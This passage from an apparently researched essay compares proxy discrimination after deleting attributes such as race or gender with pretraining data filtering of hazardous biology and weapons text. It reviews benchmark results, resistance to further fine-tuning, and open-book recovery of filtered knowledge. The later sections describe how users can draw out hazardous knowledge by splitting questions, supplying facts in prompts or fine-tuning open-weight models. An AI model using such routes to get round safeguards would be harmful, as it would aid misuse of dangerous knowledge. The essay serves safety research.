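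Kaestner and Wang extended the analysis to 2019. For young Black men without degrees, they found that employment fell by three to four points up to 2014, close to the earlier result, and then rose by two points. They found no statistically significant effect over the whole period. Most of the early fall came from laws that covered only state government jobs, and they call its size there "arguably implausible". They suspect that the original finding was spurious, but also consider that a stronger job market after 2014 may have left employers less able to discriminate.

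These results don't contradict the callback experiment. Very few places restricted private employers until about 2014, so the employment data for earlier years mostly reflect laws about public sector jobs. Agan and Starr studied private chains that had actually removed the question. Their experiment is good evidence that those employers used race in place of criminal records, but there's no reliable evidence that the laws reduced Black men's employment across the country. Similar doubts apply to bans on asking about salary history or credit scores. *From Information Restrictions to Employer Accountability* (Liu, 2024) says that studies have found racial and gender disparities remaining after such restrictions, which is weaker than finding that the restrictions made the disparities worse.

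### A model that learns from biased clerks

When a company trains a model on past decisions, deleting an attribute can give influence to a variable that had none before. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, illustrate this with clerks who set interest rates on loans. The clerks charge less to people with higher salaries, $x_1$, and also charge white applicants less than others. With race coded as $z$, positive for white applicants, the rate is

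$$y=\beta_0-x_1-z.$$

The clerks pay no attention to the applicant's postcode, $x_2$, but richer postcodes have more white residents, so $x_2$ and $z$ have a positive correlation $r$. A model trained on salary, postcode and race learns the clerks' rule, with no weight on postcode. If the developer deletes race to comply with the law, and the variables have equal variances and no other correlations, the model learns

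$$\hat y=\beta_0-x_1-r x_2.$$

This is omitted-variable bias in which the postcode's slope starts at zero. If $r$ is 0.6, an applicant from a postcode one unit richer now pays 0.6 less, although no clerk considered postcodes. The outcome resembles redlining, in which American banks denied loans to people in certain neighbourhoods and so to certain racial groups. Grabowicz and colleagues call the postcode's new influence induced discrimination.

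In this example, deleting race shrinks the average gap between white and non-white applicants from the full effect of $z$ to $r^2$ times that effect, or 36% of it. But the remaining effect is harder to see, and it also disadvantages white people in poor neighbourhoods. Like Pope and Sydnor, Grabowicz and colleagues propose keeping each permitted variable at the influence it had when race was in the model. They report that this kept accuracy relatively high and reduced several measures of disparity. They also found that some existing fairness methods caused induced discrimination or discriminated in the opposite direction.

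Prince and Schwarcz argue in their law review article that a company can discriminate by proxy without intending to. They say a model is likely to do this if the forbidden characteristic helps predict what the company cares about and the data don't contain a more direct measure of the reason it helps. A lender could avoid the problem by measuring that reason.

### Lenders that don't know who is a woman

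Loan data show a different kind of harm, which occurs when the missing attribute is reconstructed badly. For *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* (2022), Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues trained credit models on a public dataset from an international online lender. The dataset covered more than 300,000 borrowers, according to *AI Bias*, a summary from the Smith School of Business, at the university where two of the researchers worked. The researchers simulated different legal systems. Singapore lets lenders collect and use gender, the United States forbids both for this kind of loan, and the EU lets lenders collect it but not use it in individual decisions.

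Women in the data were better borrowers than men with otherwise equal characteristics. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*, an account by one of the researchers, gives an example in which a woman with three years of work experience is as creditworthy as a man with five. Most past borrowers are men, so a model without gender data treats her like a man with three years of experience and rejects her. Removing gender increased discrimination by nearly 2.8 times and cut profits by about 0.25%. The measure of discrimination compares how often the lender's approvals of women and men turn out to be correct. The 2.8 figure is relative, so it doesn't show how large the gap is. In one simulation, including gender in the model cut women's rejection rate by 30 to 50% and left men's unchanged.

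An invented example makes the mechanism clearer. Suppose that, among applicants with a certain financial history, 80% are men, who default 10% of the time, and 20% are women, who default 5% of the time. A model without gender predicts

$$0.8\times10\%+0.2\times5\%=9\%.$$

The model overestimates the women's risk by four points and underestimates the men's by one. If other details in a woman's application make it 91% likely that she is a woman, the prediction for her falls to about 5.5%, close to the women's actual risk. Those details act as a proxy for her gender, and she was worse off in the first case because the model lacked one.

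Kelley and colleagues also deliberately gave the credit model a proxy for gender. They trained a second model, on data that included gender, to predict an applicant's gender from the other variables with up to 91% accuracy, and then used its predictions in the credit model. This cut discrimination by almost 70% and raised profits by 0.15%.

The other variables reveal gender well, but the finished credit model didn't make full use of that information. Kelley and colleagues say that omitted-variable bias drives discrimination in traditional statistical models, but that in machine learning the cause is a change in how developers build the model. Without gender, developers construct and keep different variables. According to Smith School of Business, variables that help only in combination with gender tend to drop out. The previous section's argument about flexible learners assumed that all the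 data stayed available and that the learner made the best possible use of them. Information that a model leaves unused doesn't count as proxy use under Yeom and colleagues' definition.

An audit of real loans found a similar pattern for women. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, examined 79,251 personal loans that an American online lender made in 2019 with a model that excluded race and gender. They compared profit rates across groups, which should be about equal if the lender prices risk correctly, apart from any premium for taking on more risk. Loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%, which suggests women paid too much for their level of risk. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, which suggests Black borrowers paid too little.

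The lender withheld its own risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained a substitute model on the same variables. It slightly overestimated women's risk of default and considerably underestimated Black borrowers' risk. Adding race and gender corrected both errors but barely changed the model's AUC, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. The AUC rose from 0.665 to 0.667, well within the margin of error. Someone who looked only at AUC would have concluded that leaving out race and gender made no difference.

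This case also shows that a model may not fully reconstruct a removed attribute, even from a rich set of variables. If the model had fully recovered race and gender from the lender's data, it would not have made these errors. Coots and colleagues can't say exactly why it made them. One possible reason they mention is that borrowers with the same income differ in whether family and friends can help them through a bad month, which the lender doesn't record.

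### Signals that nobody put there

A lender can delete a postcode column, but in richer data, such as medical images, the proxies may be impossible to list. Gichoya and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, which doctors can't do by looking at them. On chest X-rays from hospitals outside the training data, the networks reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99. Obvious candidates such as body mass index and disease didn't account for the result, and the networks still did well on heavily degraded images, so there was no identifiable feature to remove. Because the networks were trained to find race, the experiment shows that the information is available but not that a diagnostic model would use it.

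Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that dialect affected language models' judgements about a speaker even when race was never mentioned. They gave the models passages in African American English and in standard American English and asked about the speaker. The models associated speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, and more often chose conviction and the death penalty for them in hypothetical trials. Training on human feedback had made the models' explicit statements about Black people more positive, but the prejudice about dialect remained. The study doesn't test deletion, because this training changed the models' behaviour without removing anything from the data. But it shows that a check for open hostility to a group can miss prejudice attached to a proxy for that group, such as dialect.

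### Why an auditor needs the missing column

The New York financial regulator investigated the Apple Card after complaints that it gave women lower credit limits than men, including one woman whose husband got a limit 20 times hers. INSEAD Knowledge reports that the regulator found no violation of fair lending law because the algorithm had been developed without gender data. Goldman Sachs, Apple's partner, had said that it didn't know applicants' gender. A lender in that position can't compare how its model treats women and men. Amazon had also removed names and gender from the data for an experimental hiring model, but it still had that information elsewhere. Before applying the model to real candidates, Amazon used the information to discover that the model discriminated against women.

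Villeneuve (2022) points out in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* that most techniques for measuring or correcting unfairness compare groups, so they require data on who belongs to each group. Without that data, an auditor has to guess. American law generally stops lenders from collecting race and gender for personal loans, so the audit by Coots and colleagues relied on estimates of race from surnames and addresses and of gender from first names. Regulators use the same technique, but it is itself a proxy for race, and its errors mix the groups together. Coots and colleagues note that this may have made the racial differences they found look smaller than they are.

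EU law has an exception meant to deal with the conflict. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of especially sensitive data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, let providers of high-risk AI systems process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers had to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They also had to limit access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they had corrected the bias. Gender and age don't count as especially sensitive data, so a lender doesn't need this exception to check for a gap between women and men.

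The EU amended the AI Act in 2026. Parliament approved the amending law in June (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council gave final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The law has since entered into force, according to the Slovenian news report *Nova pravila za umetno inteligenco*. It delays some obligations and simplifies others for smaller organisations, according to *EU AI Act implementation*, a commentary from the European research project ALFIE. The Commission's original proposal would have moved the bias exception to a new article and extended it beyond high-risk systems, so the 2024 wording may not reflect what the law now permits.

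### When hiding an attribute does little harm

Hiding information from employers can hurt the group it was meant to help, but it doesn't always. Doleac and Hansen describe two studies of the reverse of a ban, in which employers gained information about applicants. In one, a national company introduced personality tests on which minority applicants tended to score lower. It hired more productive workers, but the racial mix of its staff didn't change. In the other, employers that required drug tests hired more Black workers, and Black employment rose by 7% to 30%.

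The difference depends on what employers had assumed. If they already expected roughly the test scores that minority applicants got, they learned nothing new from the scores about the group as a whole. But if they had greatly overestimated drug use among Black applicants, a test let those who didn't use drugs prove it. By the same reasoning, hiding an attribute should hurt a group most when decision-makers believe the group is worse on that attribute than it is. This matches Agan and Starr's experiment, where employers had exaggerated beliefs about criminal records.

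The effect of removing an attribute also depends on whether the decision-maker wants the information and has lost access to it. Kaestner and Wang suggest that ban-the-box laws had little effect partly because many employers were already willing to hire people with records. In the terms of the last section, $\gamma$ is close to zero for those employers, so they have little reason to look for a proxy. Other employers kept asking about criminal records despite the law. In one survey, 21% of businesses in the Minneapolis–St Paul area still had the question on their forms in 2016. Finding no effect in such places is weak evidence of what employers would do if they couldn't get the information.

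In the lending audit, leaving out race arguably helped Black borrowers. Coots and colleagues estimate that a model given race and gender would have lowered the approval rate for Black applicants by three percentage points and charged Black borrowers 0.8 percentage points more in interest. This more favorable treatment is an error if the goal is to match a loan's price to its risk, but may not be if the goal is to narrow racial gaps in access to credit. Leaving out race and gender also led the lender to overcharge women. The effects differed because Black borrowers defaulted more often than the model predicted from the remaining variables, while women defaulted less often.

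## Does the argument carry over from attributes to documents?

The insurers, lenders and employers in these examples lost an input but kept data on the outcome that depended on it. An insurer that deletes its customers' ages still has their costs, so its formula fits those costs better if it uses other data that reveals age. A developer who filters hazardous text deletes whole documents, along with every prediction the model would have learned to make about them. It isn't obvious what would then reward the model for inferring the documents' contents.

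### Deleting a column and deleting rows

The table shows six invented customers. Each one's cost, in hundreds of dollars, is the number of prescriptions they filled, plus 2 if they are old. The insurer fits a straight line to predict cost from prescriptions. The last two columns show its predictions, one after deleting the age column and the other after deleting the three old customers.

| Customer | Age | Prescriptions | Cost | Prediction without the age column | Prediction without the old customers |
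|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Young | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| B | Young | 2 | 2 | 2.4 | 2 |
| C | Young | 3 | 3 | 4.0 | 3 |
| D | Old | 3 | 5 | 4.0 | 3 |
| E | Old | 4 | 6 | 5.6 | 4 |
| F | Old | 5 | 7 | 7.2 | 5 |

Deleting the age column raises the slope on prescriptions from 1 to 1.6, which is ordinary omitted-variable bias. Prescriptions now partly stand in for age, and the formula's predictions for old customers are wrong by 1 at most. Deleting the old customers' rows leaves the slope at 1. The formula is exactly right for young customers and 2 too low for every old one. Old people still fill more prescriptions, but a formula fitted only to young customers doesn't use prescriptions as a proxy for age.

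Pre-filtering deletes rows, at least when developers remove whole flagged documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did. But the protection depends on removing every hazardous document. If the insurer misses customer D, the line through the remaining four customers has a slope of 1.55, nearly as steep as when all three old customers were included. One missed document among millions would have a far smaller effect, but in the same direction, because hazardous text that slips through makes related text more useful to the model.

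Statisticians treat missing rows as a problem of sample selection. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, put it in the same framework as a missing variable. If $u$ is everything about cost that prescriptions don't explain, the average cost among the customers who remain is

$$E[Y\mid X,\text{kept}]=\beta X+E[u\mid X,\text{kept}].$$

A regression on $X$ alone leaves out the last term, so it has the form of an omitted-variable problem. This shared form gives the analogy little support, because the omitted term only describes how the remaining customers differ from customers in general. It contains no information about what the deleted customers cost.

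In a language model, selection can even work against proxies. The probability of the next words in the filtered text is

$$P(\text{next}\mid\text{context},\text{kept})=P(\text{next}\mid\text{context})\,\frac{P(\text{kept}\mid\text{context},\text{next})}{P(\text{kept}\mid\text{context})}.$$

Suppose a sentence about a spreading virus is equally likely to come from a page about disease or a page about computers, and a filter deletes 90% of the disease pages. Disease pages then make up $0.05/0.55$, or 9%, of the pages containing the sentence. A model trained on the filtered pages will nearly always continue the sentence with text about computers, so the filter has made it less likely to bring up disease.

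Selection can also create new patterns. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, a medical primer, warns that choosing who enters a study can make two causes look related when they are unrelated in the wider population. Similarly, a filter that deletes pages containing both of two listed words, but keeps pages containing only one, would teach a model that the words don't appear together. That pattern is evidence of the filter, but it reveals very little of what the deleted pages said.

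### Text with holes in it

Rathi and Radford's token filter is an intermediate case because it leaves the rest of the document in place. In one version, loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but is not trained to predict them. The other version, removal, also replaces those tokens with a blank marker, so the model never sees them.

| Method | Model sees the material | Training rewards predicting it | Training rewards predicting what depends on it |
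|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting an attribute | No | No | Yes |
| Deleting documents | No | No | Only in other documents |
| Loss masking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Token removal | No | No | Yes, in the same document |

Removing tokens is the closest equivalent in text to deleting a column. If a blank hides the name of a patient's illness and the next sentence says how long the patient stayed in bed, a model that can guess the illness will predict that sentence better. If the analogy were strong, we would expect token removal to leak more than deleting whole documents does.

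Rathi and Radford found the opposite. Their largest models trained with token removal did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about one 30th. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a token filter also removes medical sentences from pages that a document filter would keep. Still, training on the surrounding text rewarded these models for inferring the removed tokens, and they evidently didn't recover much medical knowledge that way. The models were small, with at most 1.8 billion parameters.

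### When the pressure comes back

Deleting documents doesn't remove all reward for knowing what they said, because other documents may depend on the same facts. Let $K$ be the deleted knowledge, $T$ a piece of text that the developer kept, and $C$ the words just before it. With $H$ for uncertainty in bits, a reader who knows $K$ saves on average

$$I(T;K\mid C)=H(T\mid C)-H(T\mid C,K)$$

bits when predicting $T$. The model doesn't have $K$, but it does have the rest of the filtered collection, $R$. If $R$ helps to predict $T$ only by revealing something about $K$, then the amount it helps is limited by

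$$I(T;R\mid C)\le\min\{I(T;K\mid C),\;I(R;K\mid C)\}.$$

In words, the model can't gain more than the knowledge is worth, or more than the rest of the collection reveals about it. These formulas also assume a perfect reasoner, and real models aren't. So training will push a model to rebuild deleted knowledge only if three things are true:

1. Some of the kept text is easier to predict for a reader who knows the deleted material (there is a payoff).
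2. The kept text contains enough to infer that material (there are clues).
3. The model is able to make the inference.

A ferry timetable can meet all three conditions. Suppose a town's ferry leaves every 40 minutes, starting at 6:10. A developer deletes every page that prints the timetable but keeps local diaries, in which people catch the 7:30 or just miss the 8:10. Between 6:00 and 10:00 in the morning, 24 times end in a zero, and the ferry leaves at 6 of them. If the possible times are equally likely, knowing the timetable saves $\log_2(24/6)=2$ bits whenever a diary mentions a departure. The pattern is simple enough to learn from a few dozen mentions, so a reasonably capable model would learn the timetable from the diaries.

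An example from *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) shows what can happen when training doesn't reward a model for inferring deleted knowledge. One training document says that Carlos is going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday, and another says that Susan lives in Philadelphia. Together they suggest that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. If nothing else in the collection depends on where Carlos is, training doesn't reward the model for connecting the two facts. But a model that remembers both and can reason may still connect them when a user asks. The three conditions describe when training pushes a model towards deleted knowledge, but a model can sometimes infer that knowledge even when they aren't met.

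Suppose a developer deletes the six-digit code to a safe, which someone chose by rolling dice, but one remaining page gives the last digit as 7. Knowing the code would save a reader 3.3 bits on that page. But the rest of the collection contains no clues to the code, so the limit above is zero. The model can memorise the 7, but even a better model could not narrow down the 100,000 possibilities for the other five digits.

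A model may lack the ability to work out deleted information even when the clues are complete. Suppose the developer deletes every page that gives the value of $2^{100}$. A puzzle page still gives the sum of its digits, 115, which is easier to predict for someone who knows the number. The clues are complete because school textbooks give the rules of multiplication. A small model that makes mistakes when carrying digits will still get the number wrong, while a more capable one will get it right. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same number as an example of an answer that a model could produce by arithmetic instead of memory.

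Hazardous subjects probably contain knowledge of all these kinds. General principles are like the timetable, since much of ordinary science depends on them. Arbitrary details that someone had to find by experiment are more like the code. This suggests that filtering should work unevenly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reads the literature as showing that it does: filtering out an entire field of science or engineering can give lasting protection, but filtering out a niche scientific topic doesn't. Removing a whole field also removes most of the clues to the knowledge and most of the text it would help predict, while removing a niche topic leaves related material in place. The paper leaves open whether filtering can work where harmful and useful skills are closely linked, as in hacking and defending against it. I expect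 the harmful knowledge to be very useful for predicting the remaining text there, since someone who understands how attackers exploit software will find ordinary bug reports easier to predict.

### Zero information is not ignorance

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, state precisely what a perfect filter achieves. They treat the safe documents $D_S$ and the harmful documents $D_H$ as independent random draws from two sources. If the filter deletes all of $D_H$, then training uses only $D_S$ and some random choices that have nothing to do with $D_H$. The finished weights $\Theta$ are therefore independent of the harmful documents:

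$$I(D_H;\Theta)=0.$$

Nobody could learn anything from the weights about which harmful documents had been sampled. Rosati and colleagues explain that this shows only that the weights don't depend on that particular sample. The model could still be harmful, because safe data can support the same harmful task.

In the ferry example, both can be true if the deleted documents are printed copies of the timetable that differ in layout, wording and misprints. A model trained only on the diaries has no information about which misprints occurred, so the measure is zero, but the model can still give the ferry's departure times. The copies and the diaries are both based on the timetable, which is fixed and not part of the random draw, so the measure can't detect it. The measure would be zero even if the developer had started from a model that could already reproduce the timetable, provided the developer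 chose that model independently of the draw.

Morris and colleagues similarly distinguish what a model has memorised about a particular dataset from what it has learned about the process that produced the data. A perfect filter prevents a model from memorising the deleted documents, but the model can still learn about the process that produced them if the remaining documents come from a related process.

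Real documents also violate the assumption of independence. A journalist who writes about a specialist paper has usually read it, or at least its press release. The article therefore depends on the paper, and a model trained on the article can contain information about the paper even after the developer deletes the paper. So on real text, deleting every harmful document doesn't guarantee that the measure is zero, and a measure of zero wouldn't guarantee that the model lacks the harmful knowledge.

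### Rare harms and determined users

The harm done by a biased lender is spread over many people, and a model that only partly reconstructs a removed attribute still does part of that harm. Serious misuse of hazardous knowledge is rare and may require getting a whole series of steps right. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others, it will complete the task in one attempt out of 1,024 on average. Partial knowledge therefore helps much less here than it does in lending, which makes an imperfect filter more useful than one would expect from the lending results.

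But a low average score is also less reassuring, because someone who makes 1,000 attempts at that task has a 62% chance of at least one success. The success only helps if they can recognise it, which an expert might manage and a novice probably couldn't. A test that reports the model's average score would show almost no success in either case.

Another difference is that a person who wants hazardous information can look for ways to get it, whereas a borrower's postcode can reveal gender only through correlation. The person can break a question into harmless-looking parts or put missing facts into the prompt. With an open-weight model, as Casper and colleagues point out, they can also switch off any external filters and train the model further. This changes what counts as a proxy, because information that a lender's model leaves unused isn't proxy use in Yeom and colleagues' sense, but unused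 hazardous knowledge still matters if someone can bring it out, as with Carlos's whereabouts.

### How strong is the analogy?

The main reason to think the argument carries over is that documents overlap. In the insurance example, fifty weak proxies for age recovered 90% of its contribution, and a scientific subject may have thousands of loosely related documents. Models also can't store most of what they read. Morris and colleagues estimate that GPT-style models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, an 8-billion-parameter model they mention could hold about 3.6 gigabytes, but it was trained on about 7 terabytes of text. Much of what it learned must therefore be patterns that apply to many documents, and these are the most likely to survive when some of those documents are removed. Rathi and Radford add that their classifier looks for text containing medical knowledge,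 which isn't quite the same as text that improves medical ability. Some influential text may look harmless and pass the filter.

Some evidence also suggests that what remains of a filtered subject is harder to find inside the model. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained tiny models on artificial sequences from three sources and made one source rare. The models' internal representations of the rare patterns overlapped more with those of other patterns, and the overlap shrank as the rare source became more common. They then trained models with a billion parameters on clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum full of toxic posts. Models trained on more 4chan text were more toxic by default, but their toxicity was also easier to detect in their internal activity and, up to a point, easier to suppress.

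This is the closest parallel to an attribute that becomes harder to see after deletion. However, a tone of voice is different from technical knowledge, and models can pick it up from ordinary text. Rathi and Radford ran a similar check for knowledge. A simple classifier could identify medical tokens from their filtered models' internal activity almost as well as from an unfiltered model's, but it struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. The filtered models still represented medicine as a subject, but in much less detail.

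The argument against the analogy is that document filtering lacks its central mechanism. Deleting a document usually deletes the outcome too, so any remaining reward for inferring the missing knowledge has to come from text that the developer considered harmless. That text may not contain enough clues to recover the arbitrary details that often make knowledge usable. The token removal result also counts against the analogy, because the models did badly even though the reward for guessing was strongest there.

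Examples of deleted material coming back can be weaker evidence than they seem. Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures, which can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse. But its training data included people's own photographs of him, for instance from Disney World, so it didn't have to infer him from other cartoon mice. A model could also produce a deleted phone number, as they point out, because it knows what phone numbers look like, but it could produce millions of wrong numbers the same way.

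I find the case against the analogy more convincing as an account of what training does by default. The case for it is stronger for principles that run through a whole field, and for models that can combine facts when asked to. Neither argument shows how much hazardous knowledge a model could recover in practice. Casper and colleagues list that as an open problem, including how much innocuous data it would take and how the answer changes as models grow.

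## What do language models still know after their training text is filtered?

Researchers can measure what a model still knows after filtering by training the same model twice from scratch, once on all the text and once on the filtered text, and giving both versions the same test. O'Brien and colleagues did this for dangerous biology, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Rathi and Radford for medicine. If a filtered model still does better than chance, the extra correct answers come from text the filter missed, transfer from adjacent data or clever guessing. The experiments can't fully separate these sources, but they put an upper limit on how much adjacent data could have added to the scores.

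### Two filters for dangerous biology

O'Brien and colleagues used the same 6.9-billion-parameter design for every model and trained each one on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion tokens came from about 410 million web pages. The last 50 billion were used for annealing, a final stage of training on a richer mix of text. Half of that mix was web pages, and nearly a quarter was scientific papers.

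To build the blocklist, the researchers had a language model pick out technical terms from 15,231 papers that the makers of WMDP had labelled as close to hazardous knowledge. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its uses in the labelled biology papers came from those close to hazardous knowledge, which left 6,178 terms. On labelled test documents, the blocklist alone had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44% to 58%, so about half of what it flagged was harmless.

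The strong filter deleted every document with two or more of these terms, without using the classifier. That removed 8.4% of the web pages and 9.4% of the annealing documents. The weak filter treated the web pages the same way, but in the annealing stage it kept documents that the classifier rated harmless, so it deleted only 5.0% of the annealing documents. It was still strict, because it deleted anything the classifier gave more than about a 1% chance of being hazardous. The deleted documents included an encyclopedia article about a college basketball tournament that COVID-19 cut short, and a news story about oil prices during the pandemic.

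This strictness affects what the experiment can show about proxies, because a filter that deletes one web page in twelve also deletes a lot of related text. The filtered models therefore had less to infer from than they would have had after a precise filter.

### Near chance on one test but not the other

The table gives the main results. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and the last column averages it with three tests of reading and everyday reasoning. The cloze version of the WMDP biology test does not present the four answers to the model together.

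| Model | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, cloze | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

General scores barely changed, and the weakly filtered model's average was higher than the unfiltered model's. But O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of their separate score for harmless biology, because those subjects overlap too much with the WMDP benchmark. It is therefore less clear how much filtering harms legitimate work in the subjects closest to the filtered material.

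Random guessing would score 25% on average on both versions of the biology test. On the 1,076 cloze questions, a guesser's score would fall within 2.6 points of that average 95% of the time, and neither filtered model did detectably better than guessing. On the multiple-choice version, both scored about ten points above chance, far too much to be luck. The common summary that filtering brought the models close to chance is therefore true only of the cloze version.

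A simple correction for guessing makes the scores easier to compare. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest at random among four options, its score is

$$s=k+\frac{1-k}{4},\qquad\text{so}\qquad k=\frac{s-0.25}{0.75}.$$

By this measure, the unfiltered model had learned 24% of the multiple-choice answers and the weakly filtered model 12%. On the cloze version, the figures were 15% and 2%.

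The 12% is probably too high, because models don't guess at random. The table's multiple-choice scores cover the 868 questions left after O'Brien and colleagues removed 405 that three other models had all answered correctly when shown only the answer options.

Discarding those questions didn't remove all the clues. Shown only the options, the best of the three models, Llama 3.3 70B, correctly answered 54.67% of the 1,273 original questions, or about 696. Subtracting the 405 discarded questions leaves 291 correct answers out of 868, or 33.5%. So on the set meant to prevent guessing, Llama did about as well without seeing the questions as the filtered models did when shown them. Llama is ten times their size and may be much better at spotting clues, but guesswork could plausibly account for most of the filtered models' correct answers.

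Guessing can depend on knowledge, though. On the 405 discarded questions, the unfiltered model scored 73%, the weakly filtered model 57% and the strongly filtered model 49%. Filtering should have made little difference if the models had relied only on clues such as answer length. Presumably a model that knows more biology can rule out more of the false options.

The filtered models might also have done worse because they had seen fewer exam questions in training. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, which they had screened with the blocklist. Both gained about two points, and the gap between them stayed at about ten.

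Another experiment suggests that a model's score can rise without any new knowledge. The researchers rewrote hazardous papers to contain false biology and mixed them into the training text, hoping to lower the filtered models' scores further. The scores often rose instead. The researchers suspect that training on text that sounded like biology made the models better at exploiting clues in the test.

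The cloze result is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the facts WMDP tests, but it doesn't measure the ability to carry out a dangerous task. The unfiltered model didn't know much either. It scored 43%, while other open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters score 56% to 65% on the same 868 questions. A more capable model might have inferred more from the same filtered text.

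### Putting general biology back

After the weak filter removed documents from the annealing mix, O'Brien and colleagues replaced them with documents that contained blocklisted terms but had passed the classifier, to keep the amount of science in the mix about the same. These replacements are good candidates for adjacent data because they share the vocabulary of the hazardous papers. The strongly filtered model was not trained on any of them.

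If models easily rebuild hazardous knowledge from neighbouring science, the weakly filtered model should have done better than the strongly filtered one on the biology test. It scored 2.3 points higher on the cloze version and 1.4 points lower on the multiple-choice one, and both differences are small enough to be chance. Its MMLU score was 1.6 points higher, and it scored 54% on a reading test, compared with 47% for the strongly filtered model. Replacing the deleted text with general biology therefore seems to have helped general ability without clearly restoring hazardous knowledge.

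This comparison wasn't designed to test replacement. The two models differ in both what the filter deleted and what the researchers added, there is only one of each, and the annealing stage made up only 9% of training. Another model slightly eases the problem of the short annealing stage. Its classifier also restored harmless documents from the 500 billion tokens of web pages, so it was trained on much more text containing blocklisted terms. It scored 35.3% on the multiple-choice version and 25.7% on the cloze version, about the same as the others.

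This is some of the study's best evidence against strong transfer from adjacent data. But it applies only to models of this size and to the facts this benchmark covers, many of which are specialist details that are hard to infer.

### Missing or only hidden?

A model may also score badly because it has the knowledge but doesn't show it. Further training helps distinguish this from missing knowledge, because a model usually recovers suppressed knowledge much faster than it learns something new. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on the papers behind the WMDP biology questions for 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights), or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models improved but still scored lower than the unfiltered model had before any such training. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps.

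Training the filtered models on unrelated encyclopedia articles didn't raise their scores. The same training brought out some hidden facts in models with safeguards added after pretraining, so the facts seem to have been absent from the filtered models rather than hidden.

O'Brien and colleagues call this resistance rather than robustness, because they don't expect a filter to withstand unlimited training on good data. The 300 million tokens are only about 1/1,800 of the models' earlier training data, and the researchers point out that anyone who can run a hundred training steps can probably run thousands. They think getting suitable data would be harder, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

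They also trained the weakly filtered model on 80,000 of the documents the filter had deleted. This raised its score less than the same amount of text from the WMDP papers did, even though the classifier had rated the deleted documents the most hazardous. The test score evidently depends on facts from one particular collection of papers, so a model could learn a good deal about the wider subject without scoring much higher.

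The filter had much less effect when the prompt included a passage with the answer. On 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of WMDP papers, the filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts but nearly matched the unfiltered model when given them. The biology left in their training text had taught them enough to understand hazardous material, but not the facts themselves. Transfer from adjacent data can therefore matter even when it doesn't raise scores on a closed-book test.

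Filtering seems to protect less well against harmful tendencies than against factual knowledge, as O'Brien and colleagues suspected. They tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model that another team had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. In ordinary use, it complied with harmful requests less often than an unfiltered model. After further training on harmful answers, the two models had almost the same compliance scores, 0.56 and 0.55.

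### O'Brien's second thoughts

In autumn 2026, Kyle O'Brien, one of the paper's two lead authors, wrote of being somewhat worried that it had made filtering look too good. O'Brien still thinks filtering does prevent a model from learning something. But the paper mostly described what filtering could do, and O'Brien now thinks it should have stressed that filtering isn't enough for open-weight models, because users can train them further or put the missing information in the prompt.

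O'Brien and colleagues had argued in a footnote that a model with a search tool adds little for someone who could use the tool directly. In hindsight, O'Brien thinks this argument relied too much on what chatbots were like in the summer of 2025. By late 2026, O'Brien was getting a great deal of help from AI agents that ran experiments around the clock, despite already knowing how to program. Someone who can find a dangerous paper might likewise gain a lot from a model that can read it and do some of the work.

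This doesn't change the measurements, but it makes the open-book result more worrying and the closed-book result less reassuring. A model's ignorance of certain facts matters less if it is good at using them once it has them. O'Brien also expects aggressive filtering to stop working as models become more capable.

### A smaller drop at Anthropic

Chen and colleagues published their study in August 2025. They compared six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

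- a small language model that they fine-tuned on labelled examples
- a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with written rules about what counts as harmful
- the same large model with a different set of rules
- a comparison between an ordinary model and one specialised in harmful text, which flags a document if the specialised model finds it much easier to predict
- fastText, a very cheap classifier that looks at words and pairs of neighbouring words
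- a search for names on a list of sensitive items

The researchers used the small fine-tuned model alone for their filters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole training collection, the combination with Claude had failed, and adding the list of names didn't consistently help.

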